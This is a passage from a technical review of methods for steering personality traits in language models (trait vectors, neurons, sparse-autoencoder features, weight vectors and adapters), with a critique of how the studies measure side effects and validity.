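Removing the overlap between directions also seemed to make the text less fluent. Fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when openness was steered up, and from 3.8 to 2.8 when it was steered down. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the directions share components that fluent text needs. However, the higher fluency scores come from their earlier paper, where steering changed Llama's openness score by only 1.2 points. In the new experiment, even steering with the original directions changed it by 3.1 points, so the steering was probably stronger, which could itself have reduced fluency.

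### Why orthogonal directions can still affect the same behaviour

Two directions may be orthogonal where the researcher adds them but not in later layers. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). This turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 1), so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8. Real layers are also nonlinear, which makes their effect on the angle harder to predict.

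Steering one trait can also change others through the text the model generates, even if their vectors don't overlap. If steering makes the first sentence curious and enthusiastic, the model will tend to continue as a curious, enthusiastic writer would, and in its training data such writers may usually be friendly and relaxed.

Orthogonalisation also removes only the overlap with the estimated directions. If the agreeableness direction misses part of how the model represents agreeableness, the openness direction can still contain that part.

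Finally, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may associate the traits with one another. It seems to have scored all five traits from answers to questions about the steered trait alone. The published average shifts are all multiples of a tenth under openness steering and of an eighth under extraversion steering, which matches the ten openness questions and eight extraversion questions in the 44-item Big Five Inventory. An answer about art or new ideas contains little evidence of anxiety, so the judge may have inferred low neuroticism from an enthusiastic tone. Researchers could check this by giving the judge texts by people whose traits they already know.

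The workshop paper on framework design also reports that Gram–Schmidt had a negligible effect on behaviour. This is unsurprising for the Big Five, because their vectors were already nearly orthogonal and the method could hardly change them. A null result for the ad hoc traits, whose vectors overlapped more, would be better evidence that overlap between vectors is a poor guide to overlap in their effects on behaviour.

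### Do the side effects follow the human pattern?

In Bhandari and colleagues' results for Llama, the side effects of steering under C5 match the Big Two. Steering either agreeableness or conscientiousness up also raised the other and lowered neuroticism, and steering either openness or extraversion up also raised the other.

Traits from different factors also moved together, although stability and plasticity correlate only weakly in people. Pushing one trait toward its desirable end (low, for neuroticism) moved the other traits in its factor toward theirs by an average of 2.6 points, and traits in the other factor by 1.6. The main exception was that raising conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.1. Otherwise, the pattern looks much like a single dimension from undesirable to desirable. Bhandari and colleagues similarly describe the changes as movement along "a broader social axis".

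Blas and colleagues found less agreement with the Big Two. They steered 13 models at ten strengths and used small classifiers to score the four other traits as well as the steered one. They then calculated how strongly each of the other traits correlated with the steered one as the strength increased, using only traits whose scores changed roughly linearly.

The Big Two predicts the sign of the correlation for four pairs of traits. A model passed for a pair if the correlation had the predicted sign no matter which trait the researchers steered or in which direction.

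| Pair of traits | Expected sign | Models that passed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | negative | 1 |

The models passed in 24 of 52 cases, or 46 per cent, and no model passed for all four pairs. The test is strict because one wrong sign out of four counts as a failure. If the signs were independent coin tosses, only about 6 per cent of cases would pass. The result therefore shows partial agreement with the human pattern.

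The near-total failure for neuroticism and conscientiousness is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with Bhandari and colleagues' result for Llama. The scoring may explain the difference. Blas and colleagues' classifiers, which were not given the question, could rate an answer about checking everything twice as both conscientious and anxious. GPT-4o-mini might rate the same answer as competent and calm.

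Blas and colleagues also report a leakage score, the average size of the correlations between the steered trait and the others. It was 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 in Qwen3 8B. They describe it as the movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a movement. If the steered trait rises steadily by 3 points and another rises steadily by 0.1, their correlation is still 1. A slope would measure side effects better.

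Blas and colleagues suggest that the mismatch with the Big Two may reflect a gap between the models' representations and human psychology. This inference assumes that steering one trait should shift the others in line with human trait correlations. Those correlations describe differences between people, such as the tendency of open people to be more extraverted. They don't show that making someone more open would also make that person more extraverted, and steering is more like changing one person than comparing several. A model could therefore represent the differences between people accurately and still respond to steering in a way that doesn't match them.

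### Combining vectors by addition and subtraction

Users may be able to correct for predictable side effects even if they can't prevent them. Feng and colleagues tested this idea in PERSONA by adding and subtracting trait vectors. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 0 to 100.

Feng and colleagues began with "nervous" and "careless", whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60. Adding the nervous vector at strength 1 raised nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6 and carelessness from 2.8 to 10.5. At strength 2, the scores reached 96.8 and 18.2. They describe the side effect on carelessness as less than 20 per cent of the main effect, which is true at strength 2, but it was 24 per cent at strength 1.

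The side effect was still much smaller than expected from the cosine similarity. Adding the careless vector at strength 1 raised carelessness to 83.8. If the two vectors have similar lengths, adding the nervous vector moves the activation about 60 per cent as far along the careless direction, but it had less than a tenth of the effect on carelessness. The model may start to sound careless only after the activation has moved fairly far in that direction. Together with Bhandari and colleagues' results, this shows that cosine similarity is a poor predictor of side effects.

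Feng and colleagues then added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together. Inventiveness reached 87.9, compared with 88.4 for the inventive vector alone, and nervousness reached 44.8, compared with 45.6 for the nervous vector alone. Carelessness was 11.2, which equals the baseline of 2.8 plus the side effects of the two vectors used separately (0.7 and 7.7). This is good evidence that effects can add up, but it covers only one pair of vectors at one strength, and the two vectors barely overlap.

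In a further test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. In layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They conclude that the two vectors are causally independent.

Feng and colleagues' test of single vectors suggests that the compassionate vector's effect on agreeableness depends on the outgoing vector. When they subtracted the compassionate vector alone, compassion fell from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector present, it fell only from 91.0 to 85.3. If both tests used the same questions, the outgoing vector prevented most of the drop. The effect on extraversion did not depend on the compassionate vector.

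Subtracting one vector from another can isolate a trait by cancelling a side effect. Feng and colleagues report that subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing vector kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness.

Cancelling a large side effect can remove most of the intended effect. Under C5 in Llama, steering openness changed openness by 2.9 points and agreeableness by 2.7, while steering agreeableness changed openness by 2.9 and agreeableness by 3.7. If the effects add, cancelling the change in agreeableness takes a push of −0.74 along the agreeableness direction, which reduces the change in openness from 2.9 points to about 0.8. Both pushes would have to be nearly four times as strong to restore the full change in openness, and that would probably damage the text.

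PERSONA also combines vectors automatically during a conversation. Before each reply, the model sets a strength from −2 to 2 for each trait to suit the situation. The system drops strengths between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds up the remaining vectors. Feng and colleagues tested it on 800 conversational scenarios, such as an overworked food-truck owner answering an invitation. A judge preferred the steered replies to ordinary ones in 73 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Combined vectors can therefore be useful, but the judge compared whole replies, so the test didn't measure whether unintended traits changed.

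### Training each direction to tolerate the others

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address a different problem with combining vectors. A probe trained on ordinary activations may work poorly once another vector has shifted them. Their method, sequential adaptive steering, trains the probes one after another:

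1. Train a logistic probe for one trait on ordinary activations, and use its weights as the steering vector.
2. Add that vector at random strengths while the model reads the training texts for the next trait.
3. Train the next probe on a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones.
4. Repeat for the remaining traits, each time adding all the earlier vectors.

The random shifts act as noise along the earlier directions, so the next probe gives those directions less weight. Suppose the mean difference for openness is (0.5, 1), the extraversion vector is (1, 0), and the activations have a variance of 1 in each coordinate. By the rule from the earlier logistic example, the best weights are (0.5, 1). If random extraversion steering raises the variance of the first coordinate to 5, the best weights become (0.1, 1), and their cosine with the extraversion vector falls from 0.45 to 0.10.

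Hoppe and colleagues observed the same change in Llama 3 8B. Independently trained probes overlapped considerably, especially those for extraversion and openness, and training them sequentially greatly reduced the overlap. The initial overlap is further evidence that estimators other than mean differences can also produce correlated directions.

The researchers then tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, and lower values generally indicate more coherent text.

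| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Independently trained probes | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 27.2 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
| Sequential training, random layers | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

Sequential training produced much larger changes than independent probes and damaged the text less. Hoppe and colleagues chose the layer where high-trait and low-trait texts were furthest apart relative to their scatter. The method had almost no effect in randomly chosen layers.

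They attribute the improvement to less overlap and better tolerance of shifted activations, but they didn't test the two separately. Applying symmetric orthonormalisation to the independent probes would do so. If those probes then worked as well as the sequential ones, removing the overlap would be enough to produce the improvement.

The experiment also tries to change three traits at once, and its main scores cover only those three. To show that one trait can be moved without moving the others, Hoppe and colleagues would need to steer each trait separately and report the changes in the other four, as Bhandari and colleagues did.

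### Are combined traits sums of single traits?

Adding trait vectors assumes that a model represents a combination of traits as the sum of its parts. But an anxious, inventive person might have qualities that neither trait suggests alone. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with the eight functions in Carl Jung's theory of personality: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory lacks the empirical support of the Big Five, and the paper uses it only as a set of labels for behaviour.

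They built a collection of more than 2,100 fictional characters. A large Llama model wrote a self-description for each, using traits from human ratings, and smaller models answered a questionnaire in character. For each function, Zai and colleagues took the mean difference between the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring characters. For a combination of two functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and repeated the procedure. They then looked for the weighted sum of the single directions closest to the joint direction:

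u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The residual is the length of the part of u₁₂ that the sum can't reproduce. The joint direction has length 1, so a residual of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no match. The table gives averages over 12 combinations.

| Model | Matching single functions | Unrelated functions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
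| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A residual of 0.38 means that the sum accounts for about 86 per cent of the joint direction's squared length. Single functions therefore explain most of each combination, but Zai and colleagues argue that the remainder shows structure that single functions do not explain.

Sampling error could also explain the difference between the joint direction and the fitted sum. Each direction depends on ten characters at each end, and different characters would give somewhat different directions even if the model represented combinations as exact sums. Zai and colleagues could test this by estimating the same joint direction from two separate groups of characters. If the two estimates differed by as much as the joint direction differs from the fitted sum, there would be no need to assume extra structure. The joint direction may also match the fitted sum more closely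 than it otherwise would, because the same characters may appear in both the single-trait and joint groups.

The unrelated functions fit much better than random vectors, so all the directions share a component. Part of that component may reflect a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. The scoring gives ordinary items a weight of 0.7 and reverse-keyed items 0.3, so a character who strongly agreed with everything would score 70 out of 100 on each of the eight functions. A contrast between high and low scorers would then partly separate characters who agree readily from those who don't.

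The low residuals in Gemma are also weaker evidence of combined traits than they appear. For introverted feeling with extraverted thinking, the residual was only 0.08, but the weights were 0.02 for feeling and 1.02 for thinking, so the joint direction was almost the same as the thinking direction.

Zai and colleagues steered Llama with the joint direction for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, and both questionnaire scores changed. They didn't steer with the fitted sum, so it is unclear whether the part of the joint direction that the sum misses affects behaviour. PERSONA's test with "inventive" and "nervous" suggests that a simple sum can be enough for two traits, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the sum with a direction extracted from people who were both inventive and nervous.

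## Do single neurons, learned features or weight changes work better than directions?

Adding a trait direction often changes other traits, and at high strength it damages the text. Researchers have therefore tried changing neurons, attention heads, features learned by sparse autoencoders, and the model's weights instead. None consistently beats a good steering vector or a written prompt, though direct comparisons are scarce. A method that works well for one trait can also work poorly when researchers set all five at once.

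### What is a neuron?

Each layer of Llama 3 8B has a feed-forward network that expands a token's 4,096 numbers into 14,336 and then compresses them back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 intermediate values is a neuron. A trait direction instead combines all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream.

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, control personality through these neurons. They write the network's output as

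output = (σ(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

Here x is the token's vector, each W is a matrix of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. A neuron's value is one of the numbers in σ(xW₁). Raising neuron i by an amount Δ adds this to the residual stream:

Δ × (xW₃)ᵢ × (row i of W₂)

Each neuron's direction is its row of W₂. The size and even the sign of the push along that direction depend on the current text through (xW₃)ᵢ, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

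### Selecting and changing the neurons

Deng and colleagues built PersonalityBench, a collection of questions about everyday dilemmas, to find neurons that matter for personality. GPT-4o wrote the questions from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and common topics such as technology and art, then revised those that seemed to favour a particular answer. A typical question is whether you would approach an influential person who could help your career at a social event.

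The collection has 180,000 questions for finding neurons and about 90 per trait for testing. Five students checked a sample of 400. For every trait, most of the students agreed that at least 90 per cent of the questions would separate people at opposite ends of the trait.

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the questions twice, once with a description of the high pole in the prompt and once with a description of the low pole.
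2. For each neuron, the researchers calculate the share of generated tokens on which its value is above zero.
3. They subtract the low-pole share from the high-pole share to get δ. They keep neurons with a δ above 0.10 or below −0.10.
4. To raise the trait without a description, they increase the high-pole neurons and set any positive values of the low-pole neurons to zero. To lower it, they do the reverse.

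The increase in step 4 is

γ × a₉₅ × f(δ), where f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

The constant γ sets the overall strength (1.4 in Llama), and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal values. Suppose a neuron is above zero for 55 per cent of tokens in extraverted answers and 40 per cent in introverted ones. Then δ is 0.15 and f(δ) is 0.5. If a₉₅ is also 0.5, the neuron's value rises by 0.35. With the same a₉₅, a neuron with a δ of 0.35 would rise by 0.62.

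The method changes about 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama 3 8B, roughly 4 per cent of the total, so its results are not evidence that a single neuron controls extraversion.

### Neurons matched a written prompt

ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how strongly it expressed the intended pole. The table adds the averages for the high and low poles, so the maximum is 10. ActAdd is an early steering method that adds the difference between the activations of two opposing prompts to one layer.

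| Method, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trait expression | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one trait adjective | 8.39 | 9.94 |
| P² prompt | 9.43 | 9.92 |
| Neurons | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| ActAdd | 8.20 | 8.87 |
| Attention heads | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.84 |

Neurons tied with P² on average, but they did better on neuroticism (9.92 to 9.54) and worse on openness (8.50 to 9.21). Five human judges also ranked the best methods about equally, with average ranks of 2.27 for neurons, 2.32 for P² and 2.37 for fine-tuning (lower is better).

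In three other models, the neuron method beat P² on average, most clearly in Qwen 2.5 7B (9.47 to 8.27). Part of that lead comes from P² being a weak baseline in Qwen, where it did worse than a prompt with a single adjective.

The table doesn't show that neurons are better than directions in general. ActAdd contrasts prompts rather than large sets of texts, and its low fluency suggests that its strength or layer was poorly chosen. Blas and colleagues tuned both settings for each trait and found that their vectors usually beat P².

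Changing neurons can also make a model less accurate. When Deng and colleagues raised neuroticism, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 76.5 to 69.5 per cent, and the answers sounded anxious and unsure. Raising conscientiousness improved every benchmark score by less than one point. The trait scores cover only the trait that the researchers were changing, so they don't show whether changing neurons affects the other four traits less than using directions does.

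The location of the selected neurons is a poor guide to where the intervention works. Most were in the deeper layers, but the middle layers had the largest effect when the researchers changed only one layer or five consecutive layers. Changing all the layers worked better still. Late neurons may differ between extraverted and introverted answers because the model is about to write different words, not because these neurons determine its personality.

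### Neurons that change a probe but not the answer

Harada and Hamada looked for neurons that respond to the trait a questionnaire item is about. For each neuron, they ranked 60 Big Five items by the neuron's value and calculated the average precision for each trait, which is 1 if all of that trait's items come first. In Llama 3 8B, the 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

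The sets of neurons for different traits overlapped much less than random sets would. The overlap didn't match the Big Two grouping, since agreeableness and conscientiousness shared relatively few neurons. The measure used to select the neurons gives higher scores to those that respond to one trait and not the others, so the low overlap is partly a result of the selection.

Harada and Hamada then changed the most selective 30 per cent of neurons. They set those for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their values, and those for the item's actual trait to the 1st percentile. At layer 16, a linear probe then classified items as the target trait in more than 80 per cent of cases for some traits. This is an easy test, because they used the same 60 items to train the probe and choose the neurons.

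The effect on the model's own answers was weaker. When Llama had to name the trait an item measured, changing 30 per cent of the neurons across the whole model shifted at most about half of the answers to the target trait. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead. Changing only layer 16 was enough to change the probe's output but had almost no effect on Llama's answers.

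Information that a probe can read at one layer may therefore have little influence on what the model writes. But the answers in this experiment were single-word labels. A model could label a statement "extraversion" without sounding extraverted, so the result doesn't show how these neurons would affect free text.

### Attention heads and individual people

Attention heads are parallel units in a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) steer these heads with a method called Personality Activation Search (PAS). PAS aims to make a model answer a questionnaire as a particular person would, rather than to push a trait as far as possible.

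For each person, PAS turns questionnaire items into questions with the answer "Yes" or "No" and trains a logistic probe on each attention head's activations. It keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples. While the model generates text, PAS shifts each selected head's output along the direction of that head's probe. It tries strengths from 0 to 10 and keeps the one that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

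Zhu and colleagues tested PAS on 300 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and another 300 people's answers to a Dark Triad questionnaire. For each trait, the error is the average distance between the model's rating and the person's on a five-point scale, so it can range from 0 to 4. The table shows the total error across the Big Five traits and the total across the three Dark Triad traits.

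| Model and method | Big Five error | Dark Triad error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, P² prompt | 7.03 | 5.22 | 12.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot prompt | 5.96 | 5.19 | 11.15 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAS | 4.41 | 4.48 | 8.89 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot prompt | 4.42 | 2.39 | 6.81 |

PAS clearly beat both prompts in Llama. With PAS, this small model matched GPT-4o on the Big Five but not on the Dark Triad. Its Big Five error was still almost one rating point per item.

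PAS was the weakest method on PersonalityBench, with a score of 6.93. One reason is that Deng and colleagues used it to produce extreme traits, while Zhu and colleagues designed it to find a moderate setting. Its probes may be another reason. The training examples for PAS would let the probes be accurate just by separating "Yes" from "No", as those of Blas and colleagues probably did, so an accurate probe on a head is weak evidence that the head stores personality.

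### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time:

f = σ(hW_enc + b)

h ≈ fW_dec + c

Here h is the activation, and f lists how active each component, or feature, is. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large values in f, so most features stay at zero. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning.

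Each feature corresponds to a row of the autoencoder's decoder matrix, W_dec. This row is a vector in the residual stream, so steering with a feature is also steering along a direction. But the autoencoder learns its features without trait labels, and researchers then choose among them.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* describes one way to choose features. The researchers used 500 pairs of sentences per trait, with each pair describing opposite reactions to the same situation. For example, a boss needs a project by the end of the day, and the speaker either organises the work or puts it off. The researchers kept features that were active in many more sentences from one end of the trait than from the other, then steered with each candidate to see whether the model's answers changed.

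This second step was essential because one feature was active in 88 per cent of the conscientious sentences and only 10 per cent of the others, yet steering with it barely changed the model's answers. A language model was also unreliable for judging which features worked. It accepted 286 of 723 candidates, while a panel of psychologists accepted 138, and only 103 were on both lists.

The next table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Each figure is the share of high-trait options the model chose on TRAIT when pushed toward a trait, minus the share when pushed away from it, in percentage points.

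| Trait | One feature | P² prompt | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.7 | 21.3 | 26.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.5 | 3.9 | −4.8 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 35.8 | 15.2 |
| Agreeableness | 15.7 | 14.9 | 38.5 |
| Neuroticism | 34.0 | 9.5 | 80.2 |

The features and P² both had an average effect of about 17 points, but on different traits. The mean difference had a larger effect on openness and agreeableness. Its large effect on neuroticism is misleading, because the model gave a valid answer to only 14 per cent of questions when neuroticism was pushed up and 28 per cent when it was pushed down. In one case the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck.

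The researchers conclude that features are more stable than mean differences, but they tested the mean difference only at a strength of 2 and in the layer where they had found the best feature. A lower strength might have kept the neuroticism answers readable, and another layer might have worked better for conscientiousness and extraversion.

Some features are easier to interpret than others. The one for extraversion was most active on words such as "energy" and "enthusiasm", as well as on commas and "and". For conscientiousness, 86 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was most active were full stops, which don't reveal what it represents. The feature could still carry information about the whole sentence, since it was active in 349 conscientious sentences and only 20 of their opposites.

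The researchers also report that steering changes social skills as human psychology predicts. For example, raising extraversion improved "organisational skill" from 55 to 64 per cent. The published scores for that skill are all multiples of 1/11, so the gain is probably one more correct answer out of 11. Changes on skills with more questions are better evidence. Goal regulation fell from 39 to 29 per cent, which also fits the prediction.

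### Combining features, and the point where text breaks down

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, used the same model but combined many features from layer 19. They had the model write 12,000 social-media updates at different trait levels. They averaged the activations for the high and low levels, passed both averages through the autoencoder, and ranked the features by how much they differed between the two.

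Averaging activations before encoding them can miss relevant features. A feature that is strongly active in a tenth of extraverted texts and well below its threshold in the rest may be zero in the encoded average. Averaging the feature values instead would avoid this.

A grid search then chose how many features to strengthen, how many to suppress and how strongly. It rewarded similarity to texts that express the trait and penalised lower scores on the MMLU knowledge test. Extraversion needed the fewest features, 9 to strengthen and 4 to suppress. Openness needed 25 to strengthen. Courtis and Hu suggest that openness is spread over more of the model, but 25 was also the top of the range in their initial search.

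Judges compared steered and unsteered journal entries. The table shows the share of trials in which they picked the steered text more than 80 per cent of the time.

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Both feature studies had trouble with openness. Courtis and Hu note that language models already tend to score high on it. That can't fully explain the result on TRAIT, where the unsteered model chose the open option only 52 per cent of the time and other methods moved that figure much further.

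Text quality fell sharply once the strength passed about 20. Even before the text breaks down, more strength doesn't always mean more of the trait. In one set of examples for neuroticism, the writer at strength 10 worried about paying bills and didn't feel safe. At 20, the text was still readable but sounded calmer, with a plan to take things one step at a time. At 30, it was fragments about "the assistant's reply".

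Courtis and Hu didn't measure effects on the other traits, so they didn't test whether features give cleaner control than directions.

### Subtracting one model from another

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and researchers can treat the change as a vector. *Personality Vector* describes models fine-tuned on 10,000 dialogues for each pole of each trait. The vector is the difference between the weights after and before training:

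φ = θ_trained − θ_original

Adding αφ to the original weights gives a new model, and α sets the strength of the change. In tests of one trait at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, the questionnaire score closely followed α (correlations above 0.9). Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for the neuron method.

Weight vectors also transfer between related models. Adding the extraversion vector to a version of Llama trained to play Beethoven raised the character's extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9. Vectors learned from English dialogues changed Korean and Chinese versions of the model.

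Subtraction worked less well. The researchers say that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but all five of their published scores fell, including openness from 4.24 to 3.44 and neuroticism from 2.57 to 1.75.

The vectors probably share a large component unrelated to any particular trait, such as a conversational, human-like style. Suppose the high vector is s + t and the low vector is s − t, where t is the trait and s is the shared part. Subtracting the low vector then adds t but also removes s. The paper reports cosine similarities above 0.3 across its ten vectors. If s and t are at right angles, a similarity of 0.3 between the high and low vectors means s is about 1.4 times as long as t. After subtraction, the model also began to answer that, as an AI, it had no feelings, which fits this explanation. Using half the difference between the high and low vectors would cancel s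 and leave t.

The paper also argues that fine-tuning brings out traits the original model already represents. Its evidence is that the fine-tuned model's activations resemble those of the original model with a personality prompt (cosine similarity above 0.90). Two models that share most of their weights will usually have similar activations anyway, so this is weak evidence about where the original model stores a trait.

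### Ten adapters as personality dials

*Persona Cartography* uses adapters, which store each weight change as the product of two much smaller matrices. It trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, one to raise it and one to lower it, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Users can multiply an adapter by a number to change its strength, or by a negative number to reverse it, and can add several adapters together.

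The training reduces the shared component that interferes with subtraction. In each training pair, the same larger model wrote both the reply to imitate and the reply to avoid, so differences in general style mostly cancel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters for opposite poles of a trait pointed in opposing directions, and reversing one had roughly the same effect as using the other.

Each adapter changed its own trait the most but also affected other traits. Combining an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion left both traits close to where the separate adapters had put them. The changes in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

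There is also a limit to how strongly users can apply the adapters. With five combined in Llama, knowledge-test scores usually held up when the adapters' strengths totaled less than about 2. Above that, scores were much more likely to drop, though larger models seemed to tolerate higher totals.

Some side effects come from the training procedure itself. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, changed how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user disputed a correct answer, almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Comparing the high-agreeableness adapter with the unmodified model would therefore overstate the effect of agreeableness on this behaviour.

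The project also looked for dimensions that psychologists hadn't chosen in advance. The researchers generated 2,500 conversations, had the model answer 72 forced-choice questions after each, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. The four factors were tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Adapters trained to raise initiative and adapters trained to lower it both reduced epistemic caution, so adapters for dimensions drawn from a model's own behaviour can have side effects too.

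### Which method works best?

Feng and colleagues reported a near-tie between PERSONA's vectors and fine-tuning on PersonalityBench. With the two poles added together, the vectors score 9.60 and fine-tuning scores 9.61. Deng and colleagues got 9.43 with neurons, but this ranks the vectors above neurons only if both groups used the same model and judge. The fine-tuning average is identical to the one Deng and colleagues published for Llama 3 8B with ChatGPT as judge, so Feng and colleagues may have reused it. Elsewhere in their paper, they steer Qwen 2.5 7B and score it with GPT-4.1-mini. The neuron method averaged 9.47 in Qwen. A change of judge could explain a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

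*Personality Vector* ran a harder test by setting all five traits at once in Llama 3.1 8B, for all 32 combinations of high and low traits and at several strengths. It measured how well the intended levels correlated with scores from a questionnaire-based interview, and with word use when the model described itself. One version of merging used DaRE, which randomly drops half of the weight changes and doubles the rest to reduce interference.

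| Method | Correlation with interview scores | Correlation with word use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trait adjectives | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Weight vectors with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Weight vectors, simple addition | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Prompting clearly worked best in the interviews, but in word use it was about equal to weight vectors with DaRE. The neuron method's correlation for neuroticism was −0.07 in the interviews, although the method had done best on that trait in PersonalityBench. A likely cause is interference, since each trait involves about 20,000 neurons and the settings for one trait may switch off neurons that another depends on. The two tests also used different versions of Llama and different questions.

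There is even less evidence directly comparing weight changes with activation vectors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of an experiment on five style traits, such as formal and cheerful. According to the reviewer, weight changes had no advantage once both methods had the same capacity. The reviewer also criticised the choice of traits and found that the results didn't hold for a larger set of ten.

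A fair comparison would test every method on the same model with the same contrasting texts, tune each method to the same loss of fluency, and score all five traits after changing one of them.

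## When a questionnaire score moves, does behaviour move with it?

A comparison of steering methods depends on how well it measures the trait. A vector could make a model agree more strongly with a questionnaire item about starting conversations, yet leave its advice to someone standing alone at a party unchanged. It would control how the model describes itself, so "extraversion direction" would be a misleading name. Earlier steering results hint at this gap between self-description and behaviour. Blas and colleagues got different results from a questionnaire and from open-ended questions, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues' agreeableness vector made a model sound warmer without consistently making it more helpful.

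Psychologists check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and doesn't simply track other traits (discriminant validity). By the same standard, steering with an extraversion direction should change questionnaire answers and actual choices together, and leave agreeableness mostly unchanged. The side effects of steering are failures of discriminant validity. Evidence on convergent validity is newer and mostly negative.

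### Four measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What the model does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report item | rates a statement about itself | agreement bias; the wording gives away the trait |
| Situational judgement test | chooses or recommends an action in a described situation | recommending an action is not the same as taking it |
| Behavioural task | makes choices that researchers can count, such as bets in a game | preference for a label or position; one task may not represent the trait |
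| LLM judge | writes freely, and a second model scores the text | the judge may share the writer's stereotypes |

The last weakness is that the judge may share the steered model's stereotypes. A model steered toward extraversion might use more exclamation marks and talk about parties. A judge model that learned the same stereotype from similar training text will give this a high score, even if the advice in the response hasn't changed.

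*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) reduces this risk by narrowing the judge's task. The judge gets two possible actions and picks the one the reply recommends, without being told which trait the scenario tests. Its choices matched the researchers' labels for all 100 replies they checked.

### Agreement bias

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the effect in people. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

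Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this matters. They treat a rating x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the respondent's bias and e is noise. The sign k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Ignoring noise, a respondent with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 on a five-point scale rates ordinary items 4.5 and reverse-keyed items 2.5. Half the difference between these ratings is 1, which is the trait's distance above the midpoint of 3. Their average is 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint gives the bias of 0.5.

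The two kinds of item also show why respondents' ratings differ. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who rate ordinary items high rate reverse-keyed ones low, so the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences.

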